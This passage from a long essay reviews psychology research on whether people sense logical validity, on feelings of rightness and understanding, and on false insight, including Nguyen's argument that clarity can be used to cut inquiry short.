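The conclusion is obviously true, but it does not follow from the premises, even though it seems to. A valid form cannot lead from true premises to a false conclusion, and this one can: no dogs are cats, and some cats are animals, so some dogs are not animals. The original premises imply that some hot things, namely the hot vons, are not ice creams, but they leave open whether every ice cream is hot. A reader who already knows that ice cream is cold is unlikely to notice that the premises do not establish it.

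Psychologists call this belief bias. People tend to accept an argument as valid when they believe its conclusion and reject it when they do not. Singmann and colleagues contrast the ice-cream syllogism with a valid one that has an odd conclusion: no expensive things are mets, and some mets are diamonds, so some diamonds are inexpensive. People are more likely to accept the invalid ice-cream argument than this one. Such problems are difficult even without a misleading conclusion. Only 13% of people managed to draw a valid conclusion themselves from abstract premises of this type.

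*Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* found that both people and language models responded to logical structure but also showed belief bias. They had a strong tendency to call an argument valid if its conclusion fitted their expectations, and a weaker tendency to call it invalid if its conclusion violated them. If people reason similarly outside the laboratory, readers may be more likely to accept bad arguments for things they already believe than to reject good arguments for things they don't.

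Ease of processing may well contribute to this. People find statements they already believe easier to read, so a believable conclusion would be easy to read whatever came before it. Ease would help readers judge an argument only if validity itself also made reading noticeably easier.

### Whether people like valid conclusions more

In 2012 Kinga Morsanyi and Simon Handley claimed that ease of reading does track whether an argument is valid. They showed people syllogisms one line at a time and asked how much they liked the final sentence, without asking whether it followed. In four experiments, people liked valid conclusions more than invalid ones. Morsanyi and Handley proposed that readers automatically picture the situation the premises describe, and that a valid conclusion fits this picture, which makes it easy to take in and therefore slightly pleasant. If they are right, readers would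 have a feeling that tracks validity before they reason deliberately, and an argument's feeling right would be some evidence that it was valid.

Karl Christoph Klauer and Henrik Singmann noticed that each conclusion in the materials had appeared only in a valid syllogism or only in an invalid one. "Some ice creams are not hot", for instance, always followed the invalid premises above. If people happened to prefer the conclusions of the valid syllogisms, they would seem to be detecting validity. In 2013 Klauer and Singmann showed people the conclusions with no premises and got the same pattern of ratings as with the full syllogisms. Logic could not have produced that pattern, because a sentence on its own is neither a valid nor an invalid argument.

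The flaw is easy to fix, because the same conclusion can follow from different premises. For example, the argument "No hot things are vons, and some vons are ice creams, so some ice creams are not hot" is valid, because the ice creams that are vons cannot be hot. An experimenter can therefore show half the participants the valid version and half the invalid one, so that the conclusion itself cannot cause any difference in liking. When Klauer and Singmann did this, validity no longer affected liking.

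However, their replication used syllogisms translated into German, and it did not reproduce Morsanyi and Handley's result even with the original pairing of premises and conclusions. People liked valid conclusions more than invalid ones when the conclusions were unbelievable, but less when they were believable. A defender of the original finding could reasonably have said that the replication had failed to reproduce the effect rather than explained it.

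Singmann and colleagues returned to the English materials. With the original, flawed pairing, 22 British participants liked valid conclusions more, as Morsanyi and Handley had found. With conclusions assigned at random to valid or invalid premises, 57 participants showed no effect of validity, though they still preferred believable conclusions. Singmann and colleagues then combined the three experiments that had used random assignment, with 287 participants in total. The data were about 31 times as probable under the best statistical model with no effect of validity as under the best model that included one.

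Morsanyi and Handley, now working with Dries Trippas and Michael Verde, reasonably replied that the syllogisms may have been too hard for anyone to sense their validity. In *Logic Brightens My Day* (2016), Trippas, Handley and colleagues used easier arguments and assigned the content at random for each participant. They found the effect again, and it was large. On a six-point liking scale, 42 students rated valid "if … then" arguments 4.09 on average and invalid ones 2.82. For simple syllogisms, the averages were 3.58 and 2.89.

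Trippas and colleagues also worried that people might have worked out whether each conclusion followed and then said that they "liked" the correct ones. In two further experiments, with 48 and 74 participants, they instead asked people how bright the text looked on the screen. Participants rated valid conclusions as brighter than invalid ones, at 3.95 against 3.68 in one experiment and 4.00 against 3.76 in the other. In the experiment with 48 participants, actual differences in the text's shade changed the ratings by 0.67 points, so validity had about 40% as much effect as shade. People have no obvious reason to consider logic when judging brightness, so this is probably the best evidence that they sense validity without trying to.

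### Logic or wording

An argument can look valid because of its wording, and in the arguments that Trippas and colleagues used, wording and validity went together. Ghasemi, Handley and Stephens (2025), in *Logical intuitions or matching heuristics?*, illustrate the problem with arguments like these, slightly reworded:

| Argument | Does the conclusion follow? | Does the wording match? |
|---|---|---|
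| If the tumour disappears, the cancer is cured. The tumour disappears. So the cancer is cured. | Yes | Yes |
| If the tumour disappears, the cancer progresses. The tumour disappears. So the cancer is cured. | No | No |
| If the tumour disappears, the cancer is cured. The cancer is cured. So the tumour disappeared. | No | Yes |
| If the tumour grows, the cancer is cured. The cancer is cured. So the tumour disappeared. | No | No |

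The wording matches when the second premise and the conclusion repeat the two halves of the "if" sentence. Someone who preferred the top argument to the one below it might be responding to the logic or only to the repeated words. Comparing the bottom two arguments separates these explanations, because neither is valid but only one has matching words. The third argument is invalid because the cancer could have been cured some other way, with the tumour still there.

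Ghasemi, Handley and colleagues ran this comparison in *Logical intuition is not really about logic* (2022), asking people how believable the conclusions were, which logic should not affect. As Ghasemi, Handley and Stephens describe the results, people favoured the matching version both when it was the valid one and when both versions were invalid. The apparent sense of logic therefore appeared even when there was no difference in validity to detect. Handley's part in this work is more striking because he had co-written both the 2012 and the 2016 papers. Ghasemi, Handley and Howarth also attribute these apparent logical intuitions to matching in *Illusory intuitive inferences* (2023).

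In *Are Logical Intuitions Only Make-Believe?*, Meyer-Grant, Cruz and colleagues asked the same question about liking, in five experiments with about 50 people each. They used a broader notion of matching called atmosphere. For example, a syllogism's conclusion that begins with "no" has a matching atmosphere if one of the premises also begins with "no". The table gives the effects in points on a six-point scale. The effect of validity is the difference in ratings between valid arguments and invalid ones with matching wording. In experiments 2 to 5, after finishing the liking ratings, participants also rated how logical the arguments were.

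| Experiment | Told about the logic task beforehand? | Liking: effect of wording | Liking: effect of validity | Logic rating: effect of wording | Logic rating: effect of validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 ("if … then") | No such task | 0.55 | −0.03 | – | – |
| 2 ("if … then") | No | 0.84 | 0.04 | 2.68 | 0.38 |
| 3 ("if … then") | Yes | 0.13 | 0.07 | 2.41 | 0.38 |
| 4 (syllogisms) | No | 0.74 | 0.08 | 3.03 | 0.41 |
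| 5 (syllogisms) | Yes | 0.19 | 0.00 | 2.88 | 0.31 |

Validity had no statistically reliable effect on liking, although the effect in experiment 4 came close. People liked arguments whose wording matched, and whether the conclusion followed made little or no difference.

Even the preference for matching wording seems to have been partly deliberate. It shrank a great deal when participants knew in advance that a separate logic task was coming. In experiment 2, where they didn't know, 22 of the 49 participants later admitted that they had rated logical validity instead of, or as well as, liking. Meyer-Grant and colleagues sensibly suggest that people who are shown two premises and asked how much they like a third sentence assume the premises are there for a reason. They then look for some sign that the sentence follows, and matching words are the easiest sign to find.

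They also found that some of the arguments Trippas and colleagues had counted as valid were invalid. One had this form: if a child is crying, it is sad; the child is happy; so the child is laughing. A happy child is not sad, and so by the first premise is not crying, but it need not be laughing. If researchers who study validity can make this mistake, a reader's feeling that a conclusion follows is unlikely to catch such errors reliably.

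One objection to this work is that people often hear "if" as "if and only if". On that reading, the third argument about the tumour is valid, and people who like it are being logical. Meyer-Grant and colleagues answer that participants who consistently read "if" this way should have rated the two kinds of matching argument as equally logical, and they did not. Some participants could still have read it that way some of the time, but this would not explain why the preference nearly vanished when the instructions changed, since people presumably understood "if" the same way under both sets of instructions.

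The brightness result is harder to dismiss, because few people would judge how bright a text looks by checking its logic. But validity also overlapped with matching wording in those experiments, so they show at most that matching words make text seem brighter. Meyer-Grant and colleagues also cite work by Brett Hayes and others, in which the effect of validity on brightness ratings disappeared once the shades were easy to tell apart.

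There is some evidence that people's feelings do track logic. In *People Like Logical Truth*, participants saw a statement followed by a case that made it true or false, and liked the true cases more. For conditional statements, both matching words and logic affected their ratings. However, seeing that a red circle fits "if it is a circle, it is red" is much simpler than seeing that a conclusion follows from two premises. People may well be able to feel whether a case fits a sentence but not whether an argument is valid.

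### From syllogisms to philosophical arguments

People seem to have at most a very slight sense of validity itself. Meyer-Grant and colleagues note that their results don't rule out a small effect, but an effect of less than a tenth of a point on a six-point scale would be of no practical use to a reader. People do better when asked directly whether a conclusion follows. Validity then moved their ratings by 0.31 to 0.41 points, although wording moved them about seven times as much.

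Relying on wording can be reasonable. Meyer-Grant and colleagues used eight forms of "if … then" argument, of which two were valid. Both valid forms and two of the six invalid ones had matching wording. Within this set, a mismatch therefore proves that an argument is invalid, and a match raises the chance that it is valid from a quarter to a half. A vague feeling that something is off may be worth following up, at least with arguments this short.

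This cue is probably much less useful in philosophy, where authors normally phrase their conclusions in the terms of their premises. Few would publish an argument as clumsy as the second one about the tumour. If nearly all the arguments a person reads have matching wording, the match cannot help them tell good arguments from bad, and it may even make them worse at it. The mistaken critique of the Aunt Dahlia argument, for example, relies on a match between the "ought" in the conclusion and the "ought" in premise 1.

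Participants in these experiments also had little time, and most had no training in logic. Many saw each premise for about two seconds, and Meyer-Grant and colleagues excluded people with expertise in logic from their first experiment. A philosopher who has marked a thousand logic exercises may have learned to recognize short valid forms by feel, because answer keys show when the feeling is wrong. These experiments did not test for that skill, but it would help with only a small part of most philosophical arguments, where the harder question is usually whether the premises are true.

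In a syllogism task, people are supposed to ignore whether they believe the conclusion, so belief bias is a mistake. But the conclusion does matter when judging whether an argument is *sound*. Someone who has good reason to think the conclusion of a valid argument is false also has good reason to think one of its premises is false, even if they cannot yet say which. It can therefore be reasonable to resist an argument because its conclusion seems false. A believable conclusion is rarely a good reason to trust an argument, however, because there are many bad arguments for true conclusions.

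Changing a single word can make a valid argument invalid without making it harder to read. Suppose premise 2 of the Aunt Dahlia argument read "Everything Aunt Dahlia *says* is true" instead of "Everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true". The conclusion would still repeat the words of premise 1, but the argument would be invalid, because she might believe that Bertie ought to marry Madeline and never say so.

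## How a sense of understanding ends the search for errors

A reader could catch the change from "believes" to "says" in the Aunt Dahlia argument by rereading premise 2. Readers could find many other errors in arguments by looking a little longer. But few readers decide in advance how long to spend on an argument. More often, they stop once they feel that they have the right answer or have understood the point, and they miss the error if that feeling comes too early.

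### Second thoughts about a quick answer

In *Intuition, Reason, and Metacognition* (2011), Valerie Thompson, Jamie Prowse Turner and Gordon Pennycook studied how people decide whether to keep thinking. Participants answered each reasoning problem twice. First they gave the answer that came to mind immediately and rated how right it felt. This rating measured the feeling of rightness, the sense that a first answer is correct. Then they took as long as they liked to give a final answer. The researchers recorded how long people spent rethinking and whether they changed their answers.

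The experiments used four kinds of problem: "if … then" inferences (60 participants), a version of these with three terms (48), problems about base rates (128) and syllogisms (64). With all four, people spent longer rethinking answers that had felt less right, and were more likely to change them. Answers also felt more right when they had come quickly.

In a base-rate problem, people learn how common two groups are and read a description of one person. Suppose that 995 nurses and 5 surgeons attend a conference, and the description of a randomly chosen attendee sounds like a surgeon. The description then conflicts with the group sizes, which favor a nurse. Wang and Thompson (2019), in *Fluency and Feeling of Rightness*, write that people in the 2011 experiment answered problems with such a conflict more slowly than problems without one. They also felt less sure of their first answers and reconsidered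 them for longer. Their uncertainty was useful because it led them to spend more time on the problems that needed it.

It was less useful with the syllogisms. Take this one:

1. Some artists are beekeepers.
2. All chemists are artists.
3. So some beekeepers are chemists.

The conclusion does not follow, because perhaps none of the artists who keep bees know any chemistry. But many people use a shortcut that makes it seem right. They expect a conclusion to begin like the less informative premise, here with "some" rather than "all". In their book chapter *Meta-Reasoning*, Ackerman and Thompson (2017) report that people responded faster to conclusions that fitted this shortcut and felt more sure of their answers. They then spent less time reconsidering those answers and changed fewer of them, whether or not the conclusions were valid.

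*Response generation, not response execution, influences feelings of rightness in reasoning* (Stewart, Risko and Fugelsang, 2023) reports the same pattern in two experiments, each with 40 students and 48 syllogisms. The students rated their first answers from 1 to 7.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling of rightness, answers later kept | 5.35 | 4.64 |
| Feeling of rightness, answers later changed | 3.86 | 3.36 |
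| Rethinking time, answers kept | 11.4 s | 12.2 s |
| Rethinking time, answers changed | 20.1 s | 18.8 s |
| Answers changed | 16.8% | 17.3% |
| First answers correct | 59.7% | 60.7% |
| Final answers correct | 61.9% | 63.4% |

### How well the feeling predicts accuracy

The feeling of rightness predicts whether people will reconsider an answer much better than it predicts whether the answer is correct. According to Ackerman and Thompson's chapter, the correlation between confidence and accuracy is modest on simple reasoning tasks and can be zero on difficult ones. In the experiments by Stewart and colleagues, students felt surer of their correct answers than of their incorrect ones, but correctness accounted for only 2% to 3% of the variation in their ratings.

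One reason is that people judge their answers by cues only loosely connected with accuracy. Ackerman and Thompson's review, also called *Meta-Reasoning*, gives the example of anagrams. People expect "HIWEN" to be easier to solve than "HNWEI", presumably because they can pronounce it, but pronounceable anagrams are harder. Familiar subject matter also makes people more confident in their reasoning, even though it can make that reasoning worse through belief bias.

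People would probably not do much better by ignoring the feeling and always thinking again, at least on syllogisms. According to the figures above, students changed about 17% of their answers, but the share of correct answers rose by only two or three percentage points. Each problem had two possible answers, so every change either corrected a mistake or introduced one. Out of every hundred answers, roughly ten went from wrong to right and seven from right to wrong. Stopping early does harm only if further thought would have found the error, and these students, who were not far above chance to begin with, mostly lacked a method for finding it.

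### What makes an answer feel right

Quick answers might feel right simply because easy problems produce both speed and confidence. To test whether speed itself matters, Sascha Topolinski and Rolf Reber varied the delay between a problem and a proposed solution, using anagrams, equations and word puzzles. According to Ackerman and Thompson's review, people more often judged a solution correct, whether or not it was, when it appeared 50 milliseconds after the problem than when it appeared after 150 or 300.

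How right an answer feels seems to depend on how quickly a person thinks of it, not how quickly they report it. Stewart and colleagues slowed the mouse pointer on half of the first responses, which added about three seconds to each. This made almost no difference to how right the answers felt (5.12 with the normal pointer and 5.10 with the slow one in the first experiment, 4.57 and 4.48 in the second). The delay was obviously irrelevant, though, and Stewart and colleagues acknowledge that students may have noticed and discounted it. Speed also has only a weak influence. The correlation between how long a student took to begin responding and how right the answer felt was −0.17 in both experiments, which is about 3% of the variation in the ratings.

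Ease of reading may not affect the search for errors. Thompson, Prowse Turner and colleagues compared it with the speed of the first answer in *The role of answer fluency and perceptual fluency as metacognitive cues*, and found that speed reliably predicted the feeling of rightness. Ackerman and Thompson's chapter cites this work and a later paper for the conclusion that hard-to-read print doesn't make reasoning problems seem harder or make them harder to solve. This fits the small and uncertain effects of visual contrast on judgments of truth.

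Wang and Thompson tested whether changing how right an answer feels would change what people do. Their 64 participants judged 32 syllogisms. After each answer, they were asked whether their chance of solving the problem on another attempt was higher or lower than an arbitrary figure, either low (10% or 20%) or high (80% or 90%). They then rated how right their answer felt, from 0 to 100, and said whether they would like to try the problem again. High figures raised the average rating from 81.6 to 83.8 but had no effect on how many problems people wanted to retry. With harder syllogisms, people took about two seconds longer, gave lower ratings (80.5 rather than 84.9) and wanted to retry more problems (23% rather than 18%).

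Wang and Thompson infer that people decide whether to try again by how easily the answer came, and that an arbitrary number can shift their rating of how right the answer feels without changing that sense of ease. If so, the reported feeling of rightness is partly a by-product and does not itself end their thinking. The evidence is thin, however. The arbitrary numbers moved the ratings only half as far as difficulty did. A proportional change in the wish to retry would have been about two and a half percentage points, which an experiment of this size could easily miss, although a repeat with another 64 people found no effect either.

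Doubt may prompt further thought because it is unpleasant. Cortial, Prado and Caparos, in *Reconceptualizing Metacognitive Experience in Dual-Process Reasoning*, propose that emotion is central to starting deliberation. Petrova (2026), in *Why thinking hard feels bad*, reports an experiment in which people had less than three seconds to judge a syllogism, said how much doubt they felt, and could then think for as long as they liked. People who felt more doubt thought for longer and changed more answers. Those who felt only mild doubt tended to think briefly and keep their first answer, apparently using the time to justify it. Someone who is slightly uneasy about an argument may likewise spend the extra time defending a first impression and come away more convinced.

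People also stop looking for errors when they don't feel that their answer is right. Ackerman has proposed that they begin by accepting only answers they are confident in and lower their standard as time passes. She and Thompson note in a review that people sometimes settle on an answer they are only 20% confident in, even when they could have said "I don't know". Boredom probably plays a part. In the second experiment by Stewart and colleagues, average rethinking time fell from 14.2 seconds in the first half to 12.1 in the second, while the feeling of rightness stayed the same.

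### The illusion of explanatory depth

The feeling of rightness is about an answer people have produced themselves. A reader who finishes someone else's argument is more likely to have a sense of understanding, which can also be badly wrong.

Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil published the best-known evidence in *The misunderstood limits of folk science* (2002). *Understanding, fast and shallow*, a later paper on the same effect, describes their procedure. Participants first learned a seven-point scale of understanding from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, then rated how well they understood how 48 things work, such as zips and can openers. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of these worked, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated their understanding again. Ratings fell after people tried to explain.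 Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth.

Rozenblit and Keil found that people overestimated their grasp of mechanisms more than their knowledge of national capitals, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. This suggests that writing explanations does not simply make people more modest about everything. A person asked for the capital of Peru can either name it or not, but a person thinking about a zip can picture it opening and closing and feel that this is enough.

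The effect has held up well. In *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees*, Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024) found it again for devices in three preregistered studies with 607 participants in total. Other researchers have reported it in children and experts.

*Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* offers the explanation that people confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts produce what it does, partly because the question "How does this work?" can mean either. They answer the easier question and think they have answered the harder one. *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* describes a similar confusion in science lessons, where learners who can follow what happens assume they also understand why.

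The same confusion can arise with arguments. Someone persuaded by the mistaken critique of the Aunt Dahlia argument can easily repeat its claim that the "ought" in the conclusion came from the "ought" in premise 1. They would find it much harder to explain how a report of Aunt Dahlia's belief commits anyone to an obligation, because it does not. They may not notice that they can't explain the objection until they try.

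Matthew Fisher and Frank Keil studied arguments directly in *The Illusion of Argument Justification* (2014). People rated how well they could justify their position on a controversial issue, wrote out their justification and then rated their ability again. They had overestimated their ability at first, and those who cared more about the issue had overestimated it more. In the experiments on comprehensive exams, by contrast, students with something at stake were better at telling weak arguments from strong ones. Caring about an issue may make people read other people's arguments more closely but judge their own less accurately.

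These experiments show that people often feel they understand something better than they do. They provide less evidence about when people stop inquiring, because the researchers set the tasks and participants never had to choose between studying zips for longer and moving on.

### Explanations that satisfy without explaining

If people can feel that they understand something when they don't, something other than a good explanation should be able to produce that feeling. Deena Skolnick Weisberg and colleagues tested one possible source, neuroscience information, in *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (2008). They wrote good and bad explanations of well-known psychological findings. One finding was that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble taking another point of view and so project their own knowledge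 onto others. The bad one was that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know, which only restates the finding.

Half of the participants read explanations with an added remark about the brain, for example that scans show that frontal circuits known to play a part in self-knowledge are involved. The remark did not help explain why the finding should occur. The table shows how satisfying 81 people with no neuroscience training found the explanations, on a scale from −3 to 3.

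| | Without neuroscience | With neuroscience |
|---|---|---|
| Good explanations | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Bad explanations | −0.73 | 0.16 |

The irrelevant neuroscience did not change ratings of the good explanations, but it moved the bad ones from unsatisfying to mildly satisfying, which cut the gap between them by more than half. Twenty-two students taking a course in cognitive neuroscience also found explanations more satisfying with the neuroscience. Forty-eight experts did not, and they found the good explanations less satisfying with it, presumably because they could see that it explained nothing.

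Later research supports the effect but suggests it is smaller and less specific to neuroscience. Emily Hopkins, Weisberg and Jordan Taylor found in 2016 that irrelevant details from a more fundamental science also make explanations in other fields more appealing. Elizabeth Bennett and Peter McLaughlin combined 60 experiments in *Neuroscience explanations really do satisfy* (2024) and found a mild but reliable effect that varied a great deal between studies. It was stronger when the neuroscience was presented as text than as brain images, and it influenced people's satisfaction and sense of understanding more than how convincing they found the material. Irrelevant neuroscience therefore seems to increase people's sense of understanding more than their belief, which is still a problem if they stop looking for errors once they feel they understand.

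Plain writing can have a related effect. Lisa Scharrer and colleagues reported in *The seduction of easiness* (2012) that people without medical knowledge were more inclined to rely on their own judgment of a scientific claim when the text about it was easy to understand. In *When science becomes too easy* (2017), they used real articles written for either the public or experts. Lay readers agreed more with the claims in the popular articles and were more confident in their judgments of them. Scharrer and colleagues worry that such readers underestimate how much they depend on experts, because a simple text leaves out the complications that would show them what they don't know.

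This comes close to measuring the decision to stop searching, because a reader who feels able to judge a claim alone has less reason to ask someone better informed. But it is hard to say how much of the extra confidence is mistaken, because people do understand easy texts better. Martin Kerwer and colleagues found in *Straight From the Scientist's Mouth* (2021) that plain-language summaries of psychological research helped lay readers understand and learn more than ordinary abstracts did. A reader who can follow the text has some reason to be more confident than one who cannot. The mistake is to treat understanding a claim as knowing whether it is true, which would also require knowing about the evidence the text left out.

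The same distinction applies to a popular book on free will, except that lay readers of philosophy have no expert consensus to rely on. When an easy book obscures something, it is usually an objection. A reader can understand every sentence of a clear chapter arguing that determinism rules out responsibility without knowing which premise most of its critics reject.

### Nguyen's argument about clarity

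Nguyen, in *The seductions of clarity*, puts these pieces together into an argument about manipulation. It has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Clarity is the feeling that goes with understanding.
2. People use this feeling as a signal that they have inquired enough.
3. People can have the feeling without the understanding.
4. Others can bring the feeling about on purpose.
5. So a manipulator can get people to stop inquiring before they find the flaws in what they are being told.

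Premise 1 is mostly a definition. Nguyen uses "clarity" to mean a feeling in the reader, whereas Cooper and colleagues' rubric uses it to mean a quality of the text. The feeling includes a small element of ease, the experience of things suddenly fitting together (which overlaps with the "aha" experience), and what Nguyen calls cognitive facility, the feeling of moving easily between ideas and being able to explain new cases. Using one name for all of these is convenient, but evidence about one part may not hold for the others.

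The argument depends mostly on premise 2, which Nguyen presents as a plausible hypothesis that needs more testing. Experiments on the feeling of rightness give it some support, since people reconsider an answer less when it feels right. However, these experiments concern quick answers to small puzzles, and the one attempt to shift the feeling without changing how easily answers came had no effect on what people did next. Research on people who search for too long offers some further support. Ackerman and Thompson review experiments in which people kept gathering information that was useless to them, even when they had to pay for it, and suggest that they continued until they reached the level of confidence they were aiming for. If so, people can stop too late for the same reason that they stop too early, because they go by how sure they feel rather than by how much another look would help.

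The evidence for premise 3 is much better. The illusion of explanatory depth is hard to reconcile with Linda Zagzebski's claim that people always know when they understand something. So is the finding that people found circular explanations satisfying once those explanations mentioned the brain.

Weisberg and colleagues' experiment also supports premise 4, since the researchers deliberately produced the feeling by adding a sentence or two. Nguyen thinks that manipulators have a further advantage over honest authors, because they can design an explanation purely to satisfy, without having to fit it to facts that are often untidy. The explanation only has to produce the feeling before the reader notices a flaw.

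Ending the search early could make a reader much more likely to miss a flaw. Suppose that a reader who is looking for errors has a 10% chance of spotting a particular flaw in each minute. After fifteen minutes, the chance of still having missed it is 0.9 to the power of 15, or about 21%. If the reader stops after two minutes because the argument feels clear, the chance is 81%. Stopping early makes no difference if the reader could never have spotted the flaw, so Nguyen's worry applies only to flaws that the reader is able to find.

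Nguyen's two main cases are conspiracy theories and the use of scores by institutions. Drawing on research by Kathleen Hall Jamieson and Joseph Cappella, he describes how the American broadcaster Rush Limbaugh explained political disagreement as the work of organised enemies. A listener who accepts this can quickly explain almost any event, including criticism of Limbaugh, which the theory predicts. Each explanation feels like a small success, which gives the listener another reason not to look further. For scores, Nguyen describes a university where he once taught. Test results from his classes passed automatically up a chain of official "learning outcomes" until they counted as evidence that the university was living up to its values. Working with such a system feels productive, and few users stop to ask whether the scores measure education.

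Nobody meant to deceive anyone with the learning outcomes, and Nguyen thinks such clarity is often unintentional. An organisation may keep the measures that people find satisfying, just as a human writer or an AI system may learn to produce whatever readers like.

These cases illustrate the argument but do little to confirm it. Nguyen did not measure how clear listeners found Limbaugh's account or whether they inquired less as a result, and they may have trusted him because they shared his politics or disliked his opponents. Nguyen claims that one hypothesis about clarity would explain many such observations, which counts in its favour. But by his own account, tidy explanations that cover many cases tend to make people stop inquiring too soon.

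Nguyen thinks that a manipulator would do well to focus on moral and aesthetic questions, because people get so little feedback on them. By contrast, if a bad theory of bridge-building seems clear, people will still discover the error when their bridges fall down.

### Whether anyone can do without the feeling

Nguyen thinks that people who fall for false clarity are usually making reasonable use of a signal they need. J. D. Trout had earlier been more critical. *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding* (2002) argues that scientists and laypeople alike treat the sense of understanding as a cue that an explanation is correct, although that sense comes partly from overconfidence and hindsight bias. Hindsight bias is the tendency to feel, once one knows how something turned out, that one could have predicted it. It can easily make an explanation of a known result seem better than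 it is, because the result no longer seems to need much explaining. According to Nguyen, Trout thinks that scientists should largely ignore the feeling and judge an explanation by whether the model behind it makes good predictions and passes tests.

Nguyen replies that this advice suits thinkers with unlimited time. Someone deciding how to vote or where to spend their money faces far more evidence and argument than they could ever assess. They have to leave nearly every question unfinished, so they need some way to tell when they have thought enough for now. Sometimes they can set a threshold in advance and take the first option that meets it, but many inquiries are too open-ended for that. A sense of confusion or clarity is at least always available, and feeling clear about a question need not close it for good. Nguyen borrows Justin Dallmann's idea that people keep their open questions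 in a queue, and suggests that clarity moves a question down the queue.

He concedes that Trout may be right about projects that a community pursues over generations, including philosophy as well as science. This concession is awkward for both of them, because Trout's advice works for science, where researchers can rely on predictions instead of the feeling, but most philosophical arguments make no predictions.

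Nguyen is surely right that thinkers with limited resources need a rule for when to stop examining an argument, but that does not make a sense of clarity a good rule. A reader could instead decide beforehand to spend ten minutes on an argument, or to look for one counterexample to each premise. A rule like this can also waste effort, but an author cannot make the reader stop early by writing well.

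The need to stop is also a weaker reason to trust the feeling than it may seem, because people can end an inquiry without accepting its result. Participants in the two-response experiments cannot do this, since they have to give a final answer. A voter on election day is in a similar position, but a reader of philosophy seldom is. Someone who has only a few minutes for the Aunt Dahlia argument can put it down suspecting that it fails, without yet having a view about which premise is wrong.

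## When a sudden insight is right and when it is false

Someone who puts the Aunt Dahlia argument aside undecided may suddenly see what is wrong with it an hour later. This is a felt insight, and people who have one usually consider the question settled. Psychologists have studied felt insight mostly with puzzles, because puzzles have known answers and researchers can count how often the feeling is right.

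### What a felt insight consists of

In *What about False Insights?*, Danek and Wiley (2017) studied which feelings make up an aha experience. They showed 70 students short films of a magician performing tricks and asked them to work out how he did each one. After each solution, the students rated from 0 to 100 how strong their aha moment was. They also rated how pleasant, sudden, surprising and relieving it was and how certain they felt. Pleasure predicted the aha rating best, followed by suddenness and certainty, for right and wrong solutions alike, while surprise barely predicted it.

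The finding about pleasure is the most informative of these because Danek and Wiley's instructions to the students did not mention pleasure. The instructions did say that in an aha moment the solution comes suddenly and one feels confident without checking it, which may be partly why the students linked suddenness and certainty to the aha.

Felt insight differs from restructuring, which is a change in how a person represents a problem. Suppose a window cleaner falls off a sixty-foot ladder onto concrete and is unhurt. Most people picture him near the top, and the story makes no sense until they notice he could have been on the bottom rung. Similarly, a reader restructures the Aunt Dahlia argument when they see that "Everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true" makes a moral claim without using a moral word. *How Difficult Was It?*, a paper on how people judge problems after an aha experience,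 treats the changed representation as the cognitive part of insight and the aha experience as the affective part.

The Gestalt psychologists, who began research on insight in the early twentieth century, thought of it as replacing a defective view of a problem with a good one. Danek and Wiley point out that, on this view, false insights should not exist. But restructuring a problem and feeling a sudden insight can each happen without the other, so it is an open question how often the feeling accompanies a correct answer.

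### How often the feeling is right

*Insight with stumpers* (Ross and Vallée Tourangeau, 2022) distinguishes two ways to measure whether aha experiences go with correct answers. If people report only whether they had an aha, researchers can compare how often answers are correct with and without one (the accuracy effect). If people rate the aha on a scale, researchers can compare the average ratings for correct and incorrect answers (the correctness effect). Experimenters have found one or both effects with anagrams, riddles, magic tricks and remote associates problems, in which people look for a word that goes with three others, such as "apple" for "pine", "crab" and "sauce".

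*Irrelevant insights make worldviews ring true* (Laukkonen, Kaveladze and colleagues, 2022) has some of the largest samples. In one, 443 people tried 15 anagrams each, solved 37% of them and reported an aha for 36%. The published figures imply that they solved about 64% of the anagrams that gave them an aha and 22% of the others. In a second sample of 434 people, the shares were about 57% and 24%. This comparison overstates how well an aha predicts a correct answer, because the anagrams without an aha include those for which people ran out of time and had no answer.

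The magic tricks allow a fairer comparison, since Danek and Wiley analysed only the cases in which students proposed a solution. Correct solutions received an average aha rating of 66.5 and incorrect ones 52.3, although nobody had told the students which were correct. In an earlier study by Janet Metcalfe, people repeatedly rated how close they felt to solving a puzzle. Their ratings jumped just before 76% of correct solutions and 52% of incorrect ones. In a 2021 study that Laukkonen and colleagues describe, people squeezed a device when they had an aha moment, and those who squeezed harder were more likely to be right.

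So on puzzles, a feeling of insight is some evidence that a solution is correct, though perhaps no better evidence than ordinary confidence. The students' certainty ratings differed by 14.4 points between correct and incorrect magic-trick solutions, and their aha ratings differed by 14.2.

A feeling of insight is also unusually likely to be right in puzzles, where answers are easy to check. Somebody who thinks of "apple" can see within a second that "pineapple", "crab apple" and "apple sauce" are all expressions, and this quick check may contribute to the aha feeling. A reader who suddenly thinks that moral responsibility requires the ability to do otherwise has no such quick check.

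### The Eureka heuristic

In *The Eureka Heuristic*, Laukkonen, Schooler and Tangen suggest why the feeling is often right. A person gradually learns about a problem and unconsciously combines parts of what they know. When a solution comes to mind, the strength of the aha depends on how well the solution fits that knowledge. They treat a stronger aha as a sign of a better idea. This is useful because they cannot inspect the thinking that produced the solution, and reviewing all the evidence would take too long.

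One objection is that in puzzles like the one about the ladder, what people thought they knew was the obstacle. Laukkonen, Schooler and Tangen reply that the aha comes only after the person has changed their view of the problem, and that the solution fits the new view. This is plausible, but it means that the aha reflects how well an idea fits that new view, and the fit will be just as good if the new view is also mistaken.

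The account also predicts that an aha is informative mainly when people cannot follow their own thinking. Laukkonen, Schooler and Tangen report that ahas are rarer on step-by-step problems, such as working out 46 × 83, and have little or no connection with accuracy there. However, *Aha! Ratings as Metacognitive Judgments* (Wiley and Miller, 2026) cites studies that found sizeable connections on logic problems and other analytic tasks, sometimes larger than those on puzzles that supposedly require restructuring. This disagreement matters for arguments because people can work out step by step whether a conclusion follows from its premises.

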